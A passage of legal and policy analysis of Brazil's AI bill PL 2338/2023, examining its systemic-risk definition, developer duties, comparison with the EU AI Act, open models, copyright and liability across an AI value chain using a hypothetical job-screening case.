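The impact must be "significant" and must affect "individual and social" fundamental rights. Brazil's Constitution protects individual rights such as life, privacy and equality, and social rights such as health, education and work. If "and" again means both, a model that seriously threatened privacy but affected no social right would fall outside the definition. The drafters probably did not intend this, and the phrase more naturally refers to the whole range of fundamental rights.

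The definition is broader than it first appears because it includes the rights to life and health. A model that substantially increased the chance of mass deaths would clearly have potential effects on the right to life, even though the definition does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. Although "systemic" usually suggests widespread harm, the definition does not address how widely the harm could spread, so a severe effect on a small group might be enough.

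André Batista, a professor who sent proposals to the Chamber, wanted to define "adverse effect", one of the missing terms. *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025) describes it as an undesired, unintentional or unexpected consequence of an AI system's use or operation that can harm rights or legitimate interests, even when people follow the instructions. This definition would make clear that ordinary use can produce adverse effects. But it could cause confusion about deliberate misuse, because a fraudster wants and expects the victim to lose money. It would work better if it referred only to the developer's intentions or left intentions out.

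The bill sets no threshold for systemic risk based on the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities or the number of users, and none of these proposals adds one. Two careful companies with similar models could therefore reach different conclusions about whether their risk is systemic.

### Who decides

The developer first decides, in its own assessment, whether its model poses systemic risk. Article 29 does not require it to publish the result or send it to the ANPD. Article 25 requires developers of high-risk systems to share their preliminary assessments with the sectoral authority, but a company that finds neither high risk nor systemic risk could keep its assessment private. Sectoral authorities may ask to see an assessment under Article 12, but they first need a reason to ask.

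The fourth paragraph of Article 12 lets the ANPD reclassify systems, and the better reading is that this power covers systemic risk. Article 29 treats systemic risk as one of the levels that a preliminary assessment identifies, and Article 12 lets the ANPD correct the outcome of such assessments without limiting the correction to particular levels. Without this power, developers would decide for themselves whether the longest list of duties applied to them. A developer could argue that the power does not cover systemic risk, because the paragraph is in the chapter on excessive and high risk and systemic risk appears in other chapters. The Chamber could remove the doubt by mentioning systemic risk in Article 12.

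The ANPD could also make the test more predictable. Article 46 lets it issue general rules on AI, and it could use Article 33 to waive Article 30 for models below a certain number of users or amount of computing power. Such a rule would spare small developers, but models above the threshold would not automatically count as systemic. Batista warned that if the law leaves gaps, each authority could create different requirements, which is a good reason for the ANPD to set the rule early, before sectoral regulators adopt their own definitions of systemic risk.

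### The European test

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but starts with a model's capabilities. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act's definition of the risk also refers to the model's reach and to serious effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the supply chain. Brazil's definition includes similar effects on fundamental rights, but has no equivalent to the Act's references to capabilities or spread through the supply chain.

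The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if a company used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. When deciding, it can consider the model's performance in tests, the kinds of input it handles and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

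A company can therefore check its model against a figure, and the Commission can override the result in either direction. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Brazil's ANPD, by contrast, would have to build its test from a one-sentence definition, and companies would not have to notify it.

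### A fixed number or a judgement about effects

A large advantage of a computing-power threshold is that a company can estimate how much computing power it will use before training starts, so it knows whether to prepare for stricter rules. Judging a model's effects requires predictions about users, safeguards and society, and the company making those predictions has an interest in predicting mild effects.

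But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Suppose a company needs 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model today and later needs only a tenth as many to train an equally capable one. The later model would need 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold. The threshold could also become too strict, since models that were leading when legislators set it may later be ordinary and still exceed it.

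A regulator that relied on outside estimates of computing power might classify models wrongly, so it would need figures from the companies and a way to check them. Even so, computing power is easier to verify than a prediction about fundamental rights, which makes it useful as a first filter.

The best approach is probably to presume systemic risk above a numerical threshold and let the regulator correct that presumption based on a model's capabilities and effects. The EU does roughly this, although it must keep the threshold up to date. The Brazilian bill relies only on a judgement about effects. New training methods are therefore less likely to make the law obsolete, but most developers would not know whether their models counted as a systemic risk until the ANPD issued guidance.

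### Three models under both tests

The clearest case is a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time. The EU presumes systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. A frontier model trained with fewer would still qualify because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. In Brazil, millions of people might ask it about their health, work and legal problems, and some would try to use it for fraud or cyberattacks. An honest assessment would very likely find potential for significant effects on fundamental rights. The main dispute would be over whether the assessment should take the model's safeguards into account.

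A small open model, which anyone can download and modify, might have 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and be trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this model would need about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly a fourteenth of the European threshold. The EU would therefore not presume systemic risk, and the Commission would need a specific reason to designate the model.

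The Brazilian result is much less certain. People could remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and adapt it to write scams in large numbers, and the developer cannot take the copies back. If that possibility is enough, many small models pose systemic risk, and Article 30 applies to developers who release them for commercial purposes, even free of charge. If the ANPD considers only the harm a model adds to that of similar models already available, few small models would qualify. This choice would matter more to open-source developers than almost anything in the definition itself.

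Finally, suppose a Brazilian company takes that model, trains it on another 200 billion tokens of Brazilian Portuguese and releases it under its own name. The extra training takes about 10²² operations, little more than 1% of the original total. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. In the EU, this company would therefore probably have no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model.

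In Brazil, the maker of the Portuguese-language model would be a developer and would have to do the Article 29 assessment. It might also be more likely to find systemic risk than a larger foreign competitor with few Brazilian users. If city governments, schools and clinics adopted the model because it understood local expressions better, its errors could affect access to health care and education across the country. Some of these uses are on the high-risk list and have their own rules, but the list may not cover a general chatbot that gives a wrong answer about vaccination.

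There is a good case for judging systemic risk by a model's effects, because a model far from the frontier can still matter greatly to Brazilians. But this requires a small domestic company to make a difficult legal judgement that a computing threshold would have spared it. Article 1 requires the SIA to create simpler rules for innovation that builds Brazil's technological autonomy and for projects in the public interest. The company might qualify, but it could not benefit until regulators had written those rules.

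## The Senate text: what developers of these models must do

The Article 29 assessment determines whether a developer's model poses systemic risk, and therefore whether the longest list of duties applies. Several other duties apply regardless of the result. The table sorts the duties by who must comply, based on the 3 December 2024 text in Gomes's opinion. In the table, "general-purpose and generative" covers AI that is either general-purpose or generative, which is the more likely reading.

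| Who must comply | Article | Duty | Starts after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI developer | 13 | Take measures against banned uses | 180 days |
| Developers of general-purpose or generative AI | 29 | Assess the expected levels of risk | 180 days |
| The same developers, where the risk is systemic | 30 | Meet seven requirements before commercial release | 180 days |
| Developers of generative AI | 31 | Identify, analyse and mitigate foreseeable risks before commercial release | 180 days |
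| Developers whose models other firms build on | 32 | Cooperate with those firms | 180 days |
| Not specified | 19 | Attach an identifier to synthetic content | 730 days |
| Developers that use copyrighted works | 62 and 65 | Publish a summary of the works and pay for their use | At once (62); 180 days (65) |

The company behind a leading chatbot would probably have all of these duties. Article 30 would probably not apply to a company whose only product composes background music, but most of the other duties still would.

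### The seven requirements where risk is systemic

If the AI company that supplies the Recife firm finds systemic risk in its next model, it must meet the seven requirements in Article 30 before releasing the model commercially.

The developer must describe the model, but the article doesn't list what the description should cover, so a few pages on the model's size, abilities, inputs and outputs might be enough. The wording still refers only to a "general-purpose" model, although the Senate extended the article to generative AI.

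The company must also document the tests and analyses it carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, "as appropriate and technically feasible". It might keep records of testers trying to make the model write scam messages, or of experiments in which the model rated identical CVs under men's and women's names. The bill doesn't specify which tests to run, set a pass mark or require outside testers. Since a company has to do some risk management before it can document it, the requirement implies some effort to reduce risk, but the bill doesn't specify how much.

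The third document covers the risks that remain after development, which the text calls "non-mitigable". If the model still invents drug dosages after the developer has tried every known remedy, that risk belongs in the document. But if the developer could have fixed the problem by delaying the release for three months, the risk was mitigable, and a literal reader could leave it out. Downstream firms need to know about both kinds of risk. The ANPD could close this gap by defining "non-mitigable" to include every significant risk that the developer knows about and has not removed.

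The company may use only datasets that were lawfully collected and processed, and must manage them properly, in line with Brazil's data protection law and the copyright rules in Chapter X of the bill. To show that it complies, it would need records of where the data came from, the licences it obtained and its legal grounds for using personal data. Most of these obligations exist elsewhere, so the requirement mainly adds that a company using unlawful training data would also breach the AI law.

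The company must then publish a summary of the training data, the only one of the seven items that the bill expressly makes public. How useful the summary is will depend on regulations that the bill leaves for later, since "text from public websites" and a list of the thousand most-used sites could both pass as summaries.

The company must design and develop the system to reduce energy use, resource use and waste, and to improve efficiency. For instance, it could measure the electricity used per request or send simple questions to a smaller model. The duty has no numerical target and depends on "applicable standards", which may not exist for every type of model.

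Finally, the company must write technical documentation and instructions that other developers, distributors and deployers can understand. The Recife firm could learn from them that the company tested the model mostly in English, or that the model tends to misjudge career breaks. The company would only have to document these weaknesses, but this may be the most useful of the seven requirements because the Recife firm could then test its own tool for them.

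Only the requirements on data and energy clearly require a developer to change how it builds the model. Neither addresses fraud, dangerous medical advice or help with cyberattacks, which are among the most likely reasons for finding systemic risk. Documentation can still make a model safer, because tests reveal faults and a company that has recorded a serious danger will find it harder to explain later why it did nothing. But Article 30 does not require the company to send its test records or its list of remaining risks to the ANPD, so this pressure depends partly on whether anyone outside the company reads them.

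### Article 31 and the duty to mitigate

Article 31 requires developers of generative AI to mitigate foreseeable risks. For an image generator, this could mean studying how people use similar products to humiliate others, blocking requests for sexual images of real people, and testing how easily users can bypass the block.

A company with a leading chatbot could meet Article 30's testing requirement by documenting that the model helps fraudsters, but Article 31 would also require it to reduce that risk. Article 31 sets no acceptable level of remaining risk, so the company and the regulator could disagree about whether a filter that blocks 80% of requests for help with fraud is good enough.

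Article 31's list of risks includes risks to the integrity of information, which the bill defines as the result of an information ecosystem that provides reliable, diverse and accurate knowledge in time to promote freedom of expression. Because this definition concerns the general supply of information, a tool that lets one person produce thousands of fake local news reports might threaten it, but a chatbot that gives the wrong year for a battle hardly would. This partly answers the worry that developers would have to guarantee that everything their models write is true.

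Article 31 also lists risks to freedom of expression and access to information. A developer that makes its chatbot refuse every question about an election lowers the risk of false answers but also keeps voters from useful ones. Article 31 does not rank the risks. A developer would have to show that it considered the drawbacks of its safeguards as well as the harm they prevent.

A late change to the bill could limit this part of Article 31. In Amendment 157, Marcos Rogério proposed that only specific legislation could regulate aspects of online content circulation that may affect freedom of expression, including AI used to moderate and recommend content. Gomes rejected the amendment on 3 December, but the committee accepted it two days later, according to Senado Federal. Câmara dos Deputados' slide presentation on the Senate's bill, *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*,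 cites Article 77 and lists online content moderation among the matters outside the bill's scope.

A developer could argue that this rule prevents the ANPD from using Article 31 against disinformation. The argument is weak when the regulator asks what a model can generate and how the developer tested it before release, since neither question concerns the circulation of content. It is stronger for a social network that builds a generative model into its feed, because the same system may write posts and choose who sees them.

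The presentation's summary of generative AI duties covers synthetic content, the preliminary assessment and the documents required for systemic risk. It leaves out mitigation under Article 31, the section's broadest duty to reduce harm.

### Banned uses and synthetic content

The first paragraph of Article 13 requires every developer, with or without a commercial purpose, to act against banned uses. These include assessing people's personality or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime, and producing material that depicts the sexual abuse of children.

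This paragraph partly answers the objection that most of the bans cover only systems made for a banned purpose. A general image generator is not made for such a purpose, but some people use it for one, and the duty concerns that use. The developer could remove abusive material from the training data, block requests for it and close the accounts of people who keep trying. The bill does not specify how effective the measures must be, but a ban in the terms of service would be a poor substitute for filters the company could easily add.

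Other bans are harder for a model developer to apply. The police may use live biometric identification in public places under certain exceptions, some of which require a court's approval. A company that supplies a model through an API can't easily tell whether the police have that approval. The bill also exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence, but a general-purpose model does not fit that description, so its developer might have to act against its use in autonomous weapons even where the finished weapon is exempt.

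The identifier that Article 19 requires in synthetic content could be information attached to the file or a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content itself. A screenshot usually loses the attached information, editing can damage a watermark, and a short text has little room for a hidden pattern. The article takes account of the state of the art and the context of use, so regulators can require less where marking works badly.

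The definition of synthetic content includes text, so the rule could cover rejection letters that the Recife firm's tool writes for the supermarket chain. Article 19 places the duty on "the AI system" and does not name the company responsible. The AI company could most easily watermark images as the model generates them, but the Recife firm controls the final letters and is better placed to mark those. The regulation should settle which firm marks what, because otherwise each may assume that the other has done it.

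The ANPD must provide a software library for marking content, ideally based on a widely recognised international standard, which would matter most to small firms. Artistic, cultural and entertainment works may carry the notice in their credits or metadata as long as they do not risk spreading false information, so a film with AI-made crowds would not need a label on those scenes.

### Open models

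Article 30 applies to open models too. This seems to contradict Article 1, under which "open and free standards and formats" are to have simpler rules unless they are high-risk. Article 73 repeats this provision but also excludes anything covered by the section on general-purpose and generative AI. The November text had removed that exclusion from Article 1, but the December text still had it in Article 73.

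Articles 1 and 30 conflict less than they seem to. A standard or format is something like a common way of storing files, so Article 1 may not cover models. Even if it does, it only requires regulators to write simpler rules, and Article 30 applies in full until they do. The conflict between Articles 1 and 73 is more serious, because only one of them seems to let regulators ease the duties of open-model developers. A court would probably follow Article 73, because it deals specifically with these models. The Chamber could avoid the dispute by deleting one of the two.

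Regulators could still help in other ways. The simpler rules planned for research and public-interest projects do not exclude general-purpose models. A university that published a model for Brazilian hospitals could qualify because of the model's purpose, regardless of its licence. The ANPD could also use Article 33 for open models that pose little risk.

The commercial condition in Articles 30 and 31 matters more to many open-source developers than the licence. A university that releases a model only for research would have to do the Article 29 assessment, but would probably not have to meet the seven requirements in Article 30 or comply with Article 31. A company that gives its model away to attract customers to its cloud service would probably have to comply with both articles, although the bill does not define "commercial purposes".

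A start-up that sells the university's model under its own name could become the developer and need a summary of training data that it never saw. If the university kept poor records, the start-up might be unable to comply.

There are good reasons to make compliance easier for open models. Outside researchers can examine them, and Brazilian companies can adapt them without depending on a foreign supplier. But the developer cannot recall copies after release, so the work it does beforehand matters more. The European Union's AI Act reflects both concerns by exempting open general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 30 of the Brazilian bill is fairly close to this position, but Article 31 is much stricter on small open generative models because it has no systemic-risk condition.

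### Codes of practice and waivers

Article 30 lets developers write and join codes of good practice to show that they comply. A code could turn the vague duty to document tests into a list of specific tests, with a common format for the results. Under Article 33, the ANPD approves codes of conduct for general-purpose AI, and sectoral authorities approve codes for their own fields.

Article 40 treats voluntary membership of a code as a possible sign of good faith, which regulators consider when deciding on penalties. Membership is not conclusive proof of compliance. That seems right, since a company can sign a good code and ignore it. Developers may also form non-profit associations to set technical criteria, share experience and receive reports of risks. These associations may not exchange competitively sensitive information or restrict competition.

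One advantage of codes is that the people who train models know which tests are informative and can update a code faster than Congress can amend a law. But the largest companies may write the code around what they already do. It could then require tests that are cheap for them but expensive for a Brazilian competitor, and omit a risk that none of them wants to measure. The main protection is the ANPD's approval, which will work only if the agency has staff who can tell a demanding test from an easy one.

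The rules would be too rigid if the ANPD could not simplify or waive duties under Article 33. For example, it could let the maker of the Portuguese-language model document only its own additions and rely on the original developer for the rest. It could also reduce the Article 31 duties to a short checklist for the company that makes jingles.

But the ANPD could also use this power to waive the section's most important duties, mitigation under Article 31 and the assessment under Article 29, as well as paperwork. If it waived the assessment for a whole class of models because they seemed harmless, their developers would no longer have to look for systemic risk that the ANPD might have missed.

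Article 33 also does not require a public consultation and impact analysis before a waiver, as Article 16 does before regulators add a high-risk use, although other administrative law may. Companies will have strong reasons to ask for waivers, and the people who would benefit from a duty may not hear of the request. The Chamber could extend the Article 16 procedure to waivers. It could also rule out a complete waiver of Article 29 while still allowing a very short assessment for simple models.

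### Copyright

The copyright rules in Chapter X apply to developers that use protected works, whether or not their models pose systemic risk. Article 62 requires these developers to publish a summary of the protected content used in development on an easily accessible website, subject to trade secrets. This overlaps with the training-data summary in Article 30, which covers the whole dataset, including personal data and public-domain works, but is required only where there is systemic risk. A developer subject to both requirements could probably meet them with one document.

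Copyright holders may prohibit the use of their works to develop AI, except for uses that Article 63 allows. That article lets research bodies, museums, archives, libraries and educational organisations mine text and data for non-commercial purposes if they have lawful access. The exception does not cover institutions controlled by a for-profit AI supplier, so a company could not get around a copyright holder's prohibition by setting up its own research institute.

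If a developer uses protected works, Article 65 requires it to pay the rights holders. Rights holders may negotiate individually or collectively, and may agree to charge nothing. The amount must be reasonable and take into account the company's size and how much the AI's output competes with the original works. Payment is due only to holders who live in Brazil or in countries that give Brazilians equivalent protection. Article 66 also requires AI systems to respect people's rights over their image and voice, which matters for tools that imitate singers.

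Paying to use protected works could cost the developer of a large language model far more than all the documentation Article 30 requires. For a model with systemic risk, unlawful use of those works could breach both Chapter X and Article 30, because Article 30 requires data that complies with Chapter X.

### When the duties would start

Under Gomes's text of 3 December, the law takes effect 730 days after publication, with several exceptions:

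- Article 62 and the ANPD's supervisory powers, apart from penalties, start on publication.
- Article 13, Articles 29 to 33 and the rest of the copyright rules start after 180 days.
- The high-risk list, impact assessments, labelling and penalties start after 730 days.

These periods are in Article 79 of that text. The committee then added the rule that the Chamber cites as Article 77, so the article on dates is probably now Article 80. The periods are very likely the same in the bill that went to the Chamber, because Senado Federal lists no other newly accepted amendment in the committee's final version and the full Senate changed only Article 44.

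If the law were published on 1 March 2027, the model duties would start on 28 August 2027 and the high-risk rules on 28 February 2029. For the eighteen months in between, developers would have to compare their models with a list of high-risk uses that was public but not yet in force. If a developer concluded that people would use its model for recruitment, the high-risk duties would still not apply until 2029.

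Article 4, which defines systemic risk and generative AI, is also not among the exceptions, so it would formally take effect at the same time as the high-risk rules. A court would almost certainly use the definitions anyway, because Articles 29 to 31 make little sense without them. The Chamber could still remove the doubt by bringing forward the start date of Articles 1, 4, 12, 14 and 15. The exemptions for private use and research, and the power to correct a developer's assessment, would then also start earlier.

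Starting with the models makes sense because the Recife firm needs the AI company's instructions and test results before it can properly assess its own tool. If both sets of duties started on the same day, the firm would have to begin its impact assessment without them.

The ANPD would have only about six months to decide what a training-data summary must contain, issue guidance on systemic risk and prepare any waivers. Article 74 gives the executive two years to provide the resources the agency needs for its new role, so the duties could start long before the agency has them. The waiver power would not start until day 180, so small developers might not know before then whether a duty applied to them.

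The labelling duty also starts late. The developer of an image generator must mitigate risks to the integrity of information from day 180, but Article 19 does not require it to mark its images until day 730. A regulator could reasonably treat marking as part of mitigation before then, especially if competitors already mark theirs.

The bill may also leave out models already on the market. Articles 30 and 31 apply before a developer makes a system available, and the bill defines placing on the market as the initial release to users. A company could argue that a model released on day 179, just before the duties start, never has to comply. Article 23 requires high-risk systems that public bodies already use to be adapted within a reasonable period, but the section on general-purpose and generative AI has no similar rule. New versions would gradually replace large companies' old models, but open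 models can stay in use for years. A deadline for existing models would prevent a rush to release open models before the duties start.

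## The Senate text: who answers when a general model is put to a high-risk use

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a cashier at the supermarket chain after three years at home with a child. The chain screens applicants with the Recife firm's tool, which sends each CV through an API to a model on the AI company's computers abroad. The tool turns the model's answer into a score of 48 out of 100. The chain interviews only applicants who score above 60, so it rejects her.

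Article 14 makes this a high-risk use, and all three companies have duties connected with it. But the bill is not always clear about which company must do what, or which one must answer the candidate.

### What each company must do

| Company | Role | Main duties for this use | What the candidate could seek from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain | Deployer | Document how it uses the tool and how much people supervise it; check the results for errors and discrimination | An explanation of the rejection and a review by a person |
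| Recife firm | Developer of the tool | Test the tool and log its operation; keep the records deployers need; assess its impact before release | An explanation of the score and correction of bias in the tool |
| AI company | Developer of the general-purpose model | Give the others the information and technical help they need | Correction of bias in the model, but probably no individual explanation |

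Article 18 requires only "reasonable efforts", and under its fourth paragraph the measures expected of each company depend on its stage in the system's life and on what it knows. For example, the chain would not have to examine the model's training data, but it would have to notice if its shortlists contained hardly any women.

A late drafting change might let the supermarket chain avoid the deployer duties in Article 18. The committee's text applied the article to deployers "in the case of high-risk use". The revised text of 19 December, in an English translation of the bill from Brazil's National Congress (2024), drops those words and ties the duties to placing a high-risk system on the market. The chain could argue that it only bought a screening tool and did not place one on the market. This argument should fail, because Article 18 lists six duties specifically for deployers, and hardly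 any deployer would have them if buying and using a tool did not count. The Chamber could still prevent the dispute by restoring the deleted words.

The same argument is stronger against Article 25, which requires an impact assessment from the "developer or deployer" that places the system on the market. There the developer could do the assessment alone. Oliveira, in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, and Mecias de Jesus (2024) proposed identical wording that would make it a duty of suppliers and developers only. The Senate rightly kept deployers in the article, because the assessment must reflect the specific context, and the Recife firm may not know that the chain rejects everyone who scores 60 or less.

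The sectoral authorities would set many of the details of these assessments. Data Privacy Brasil objects that some authorities will be slower than others, so similar companies would face the rules at different times. It proposes that the law set a minimum method, with steps for preparing, identifying risks, reducing them and monitoring. This would especially help the Recife firm, because it might sell the same tool to a supermarket, a hospital and a bank.

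A city government that used the tool would have extra duties. Article 23 requires public bodies to record who used a high-risk system and for what purpose, and to stop using it if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in the assessment.

### What the candidate can demand

The candidate first has to find out that the chain used AI. Article 5 gives her a right to know about her interactions with AI systems, and Article 9 requires the companies behind high-risk AI to tell people how to exercise their rights. Article 6 entitles her to an explanation, a chance to contest the result and, within limits, human review, but it does not name the company that must respond. Article 10 leaves the ANPD to issue guidelines on how people exercise their rights against each company in the chain.

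The supermarket chain is the obvious place for the candidate to start, because it made the decision and she already has its address. It may need help from the other two companies. Article 7 allows for this by making the time limit depend partly on how many companies are involved, so a candidate may wait longer when the employer has more suppliers.

The 2023 bill, as translated by AGORA, required an explanation to cover the system's logic, its contribution to the decision, the data it used and, where appropriate, the weight of each criterion. The Senate's version requires "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information and leaves the details to regulation.

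The chain can explain its cut-off of 60, and the Recife firm can describe the instructions it gave the model. They would find it much harder to explain why the model's answer led to a score of 48. Either company could ask the model to explain its answer, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it produced that answer. A more reliable method is to run the CV again several times with one detail changed. If removing the three-year gap raises the score to around 66, the gap is probably why she didn't get an interview. This test takes minutes, provided the AI company still offers the same version of the model.

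Human review also requires more than confirming a score. Article 8 requires that the people who supervise high-risk AI be able to understand it and intervene, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The manager should at least read the CV before confirming the score of 48.

All these rights arise after the system has affected someone. Data Privacy Brasil wants to give affected people a right to take part in impact assessments, through civil-society organisations if necessary. A women's group could then raise the problem of career breaks before the tool rejects anyone.

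### What the Recife firm can learn by testing

The Recife firm cannot look inside the model, but it can learn a lot by testing its output. It could submit thousands of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, age or career breaks, and compare the scores.

A small gap takes many CVs to detect. Suppose the tool puts 20% of men above the cut-off but only 16% of equally qualified women. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester who compares separate groups needs about 1,450 CVs from each. Fewer are needed if the tester changes only the name on the same CV, because the applicants' other differences cancel out. The supermarket chain might have only 100 male and 100 female applicants for a job. It would expect to shortlist 20 men and 16 women, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time.

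Even an employer that checks its own results could therefore miss the discrimination for years. The Recife firm could find it by running tests with invented CVs or by combining results from many customers. The AI company could find it even more easily, but only if it thought to test recruitment.

Testing can reveal only the faults the firm looks for, and it will not show whether a bias came from the training data or from later adjustments. Test results also go out of date when the AI company updates the model. A tool that passed every test in March could start to mark down people with career breaks in April, even if the firm changed nothing.

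### What the AI company must share

The third paragraph of Article 18 requires companies in a value chain to give one another the information they need to meet their duties under the article, along with the technical access and assistance they can reasonably expect. The AI company has these duties even if its model is not high-risk, because it belongs to the value chain of a high-risk tool.

Article 25 lets the Recife firm request information from the others for the impact assessment, but it sets no deadline and does not expressly require them to answer. Article 32 also requires developers of general-purpose and generative AI to cooperate with firms that build on their models.

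The firm should be able to obtain the results of relevant bias tests, a list of known weaknesses and advance notice of updates. The AI company would probably refuse to hand over the model, its training methods or the exact composition of its data. Articles 18 and 25 protect trade secrets, and the firm can do its work without most of this material.

Internal test results are a harder case. If the AI company has found that its model marks people down for career breaks, it might call the whole test confidential. But a competitor would learn very little from that finding about how to build a model, so the company could disclose it and keep the test questions secret. The bill has no procedure for settling disputes between companies over what is confidential. The ANPD could create one in which, for instance, it examines the material in confidence.

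Article 32 limits the AI company's cooperation to "the extent of its participation", a phrase Gomes added to clarify each company's responsibility. The phrase could refer to the company's share in building the tool or in causing the risk. The bill's principle of transparency, in Article 3, also takes account of each company's part in the value chain.

For a model offered by API, the difference is small. The AI company takes part in every decision, because its computers process every CV. It would not have to check whether a cut-off of 60 is fair for cashiers, but it should have to help find out why the model treats a career break as a weakness. It could hardly avoid that duty by saying it only supplies a general tool, since Article 32 is written for suppliers of such tools.

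Article 25 also requires any company that discovers an unexpected and significant risk after release to immediately inform the sectoral authority and the other companies in the chain. If a Spanish customer showed the AI company that its model penalised mothers, the company should tell the Recife firm. The word "unexpected" weakens this duty, because the AI company might already have known about the fault. In that case, it should describe the fault in the instructions it gives the firm.

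### An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot

If the chain has no screening tool, a recruiter might paste two hundred CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best twenty. The exemption for private use would not apply, because the recruiter is using the chatbot for work. The chain would be the deployer of a high-risk system, perhaps without its managers knowing.

The chain would find it much harder to comply than if it had bought the Recife firm's tool. The ranking might depend on the order in which the recruiter pasted the CVs, and the chatbot might return a different twenty the next day. If the recruiter deletes the conversation, the chain may have no record it could use to explain the rejection or check it for bias.

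The recruiter would also have a weaker claim to the AI company's help. Article 32 covers models offered as a resource for building other firms' services, and the recruiter is not building a service. Article 18 would probably still require some cooperation, but an employer with a cheap monthly subscription can't reasonably expect much individual assistance. This use would therefore get the least support, even though it has the fewest safeguards. The Chamber could extend Article 32 to businesses that use a general-purpose system directly for a listed purpose.

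### When a change of purpose creates a new developer

Under the fifth paragraph of Article 18, a deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose counts as a developer. This makes sense for a product with one purpose. If the chain bought cameras that count customers and used their software to rate its cashiers' work, the maker would have had no reason to test for that use, and only the chain would know about it.

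Amendments 175, 181 and 196, by Senators Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Efraim Filho, tried to narrow the rule. They would have made a company's role depend on substantial or structural changes to the system, so a change of purpose alone would not have counted. Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. With the cameras, for example, the software stays the same but the use moves onto the high-risk list.

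It is much less clear what changing a chatbot's purpose would mean. The bill defines general-purpose systems as able to serve purposes they were not specifically developed for. If a chatbot's purpose therefore includes everything it can do, using it to rank CVs does not change that purpose, and the chain remains a deployer. If choosing any specific use counts as a change, the chain becomes a developer the first time the recruiter uses the chatbot on a CV, and so does a school when a teacher uses it to mark an essay.

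A regulator could instead look at the purposes the AI company states in its documents. This test would be easy to apply, but a company could exploit it by excluding all twelve high-risk uses in its terms of service. Its customers would then bear the developer's duties, even if the company knew that many of them ignore the terms.

The most sensible test is probably the one in Article 29, which is based on the uses a developer can reasonably expect. Under this test, using a leading chatbot for recruitment would not change its purpose, because its developer should expect that use. Using it to control a water pumping station might. The drawback is that the chain would avoid a developer's duties even though nobody had prepared the chatbot for recruitment.

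The European Union's AI Act explicitly assigns the provider's duties to a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The Brazilian rule also covers changes that don't make a system high-risk, and it does not release the original developer. After a change of purpose, the AI company and the chain would apparently both be developers.

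None of this affects the Recife firm, which is already a developer.

### An open model without support

The Recife firm might stop paying for an API and download an open model instead. It could then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as CVs that experienced recruiters have already assessed.

This gives the firm more control. It can keep one version for as long as it likes, record everything and rerun the candidate's CV a year later under the same conditions. It can also fine-tune the model to try to remove the bias against career breaks. But fine-tuning could introduce new biases that would be the firm's own fault, especially if the recruiters who assessed the examples disliked career breaks themselves.

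The original developer would owe the firm very little. Article 32 requires cooperation only while the developer provides and supports the service, so the duty may never apply to a developer that publishes a model without offering support. Article 18 still requires the assistance that the firm can reasonably expect, but that may be no more than an answer to an email. If the developer's documentation is poor, the firm must find the model's weaknesses itself or choose another model.

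That seems a fair division for most faults. The Recife firm chose a model without support and probably saved money by doing so. It's less fair where the original developer knew about a serious fault and kept quiet. In that case, Article 25's duty to report unexpected risks would matter more than Article 32.

### A tool that only reformats CVs

Suppose the Recife firm sells a simpler product that puts every CV into the same layout, and recruiters then read them all. The product may fall under Article 14's exclusion for intermediate technology and narrow procedural tasks.

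If the program only moves text into boxes, the exclusion should apply. But a language model might also shorten a long CV and leave out a qualification, or turn "three years caring for my daughter" into "unemployed, three years". The recruiter would then reject the candidate because of something the model wrote. The firm could check for this by comparing the facts in a sample of CVs before and after reformatting.

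The wording of Article 14 may exempt the tool even if it fails that check. The exclusion for intermediate technology requires that the AI not influence the result, but the exclusion for narrow procedural tasks, which follows the word "or", has no such condition. The firm could argue that reformatting is a narrow procedural task whatever its effects. The AI Act also exempts narrow procedural tasks, but not where the system profiles people. The Chamber could solve the problem in Brazil by requiring that AI under either exclusion not influence the result.

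Because of the exclusion, the candidate would lose her rights to an explanation and human review under Article 6. She would keep the general rights in Article 5 and could still sue.

### Who pays for the harm

Pacheco's 2023 bill made suppliers and operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, so victims would not have had to prove fault. The Senate's version leaves liability mostly to existing law. Article 35 applies the Consumer Defence Code to harm in consumer relations, and Article 36 applies the Civil Code and special legislation to other harm.

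The consumer group Idec (2024) prefers strict and joint liability for every use of AI. Under joint liability, the candidate could claim the full amount from any of the three companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. The Consumer Defence Code already applies this rule to defective products and services. Idec argues that deployers need protection too, because they know far less than their suppliers.

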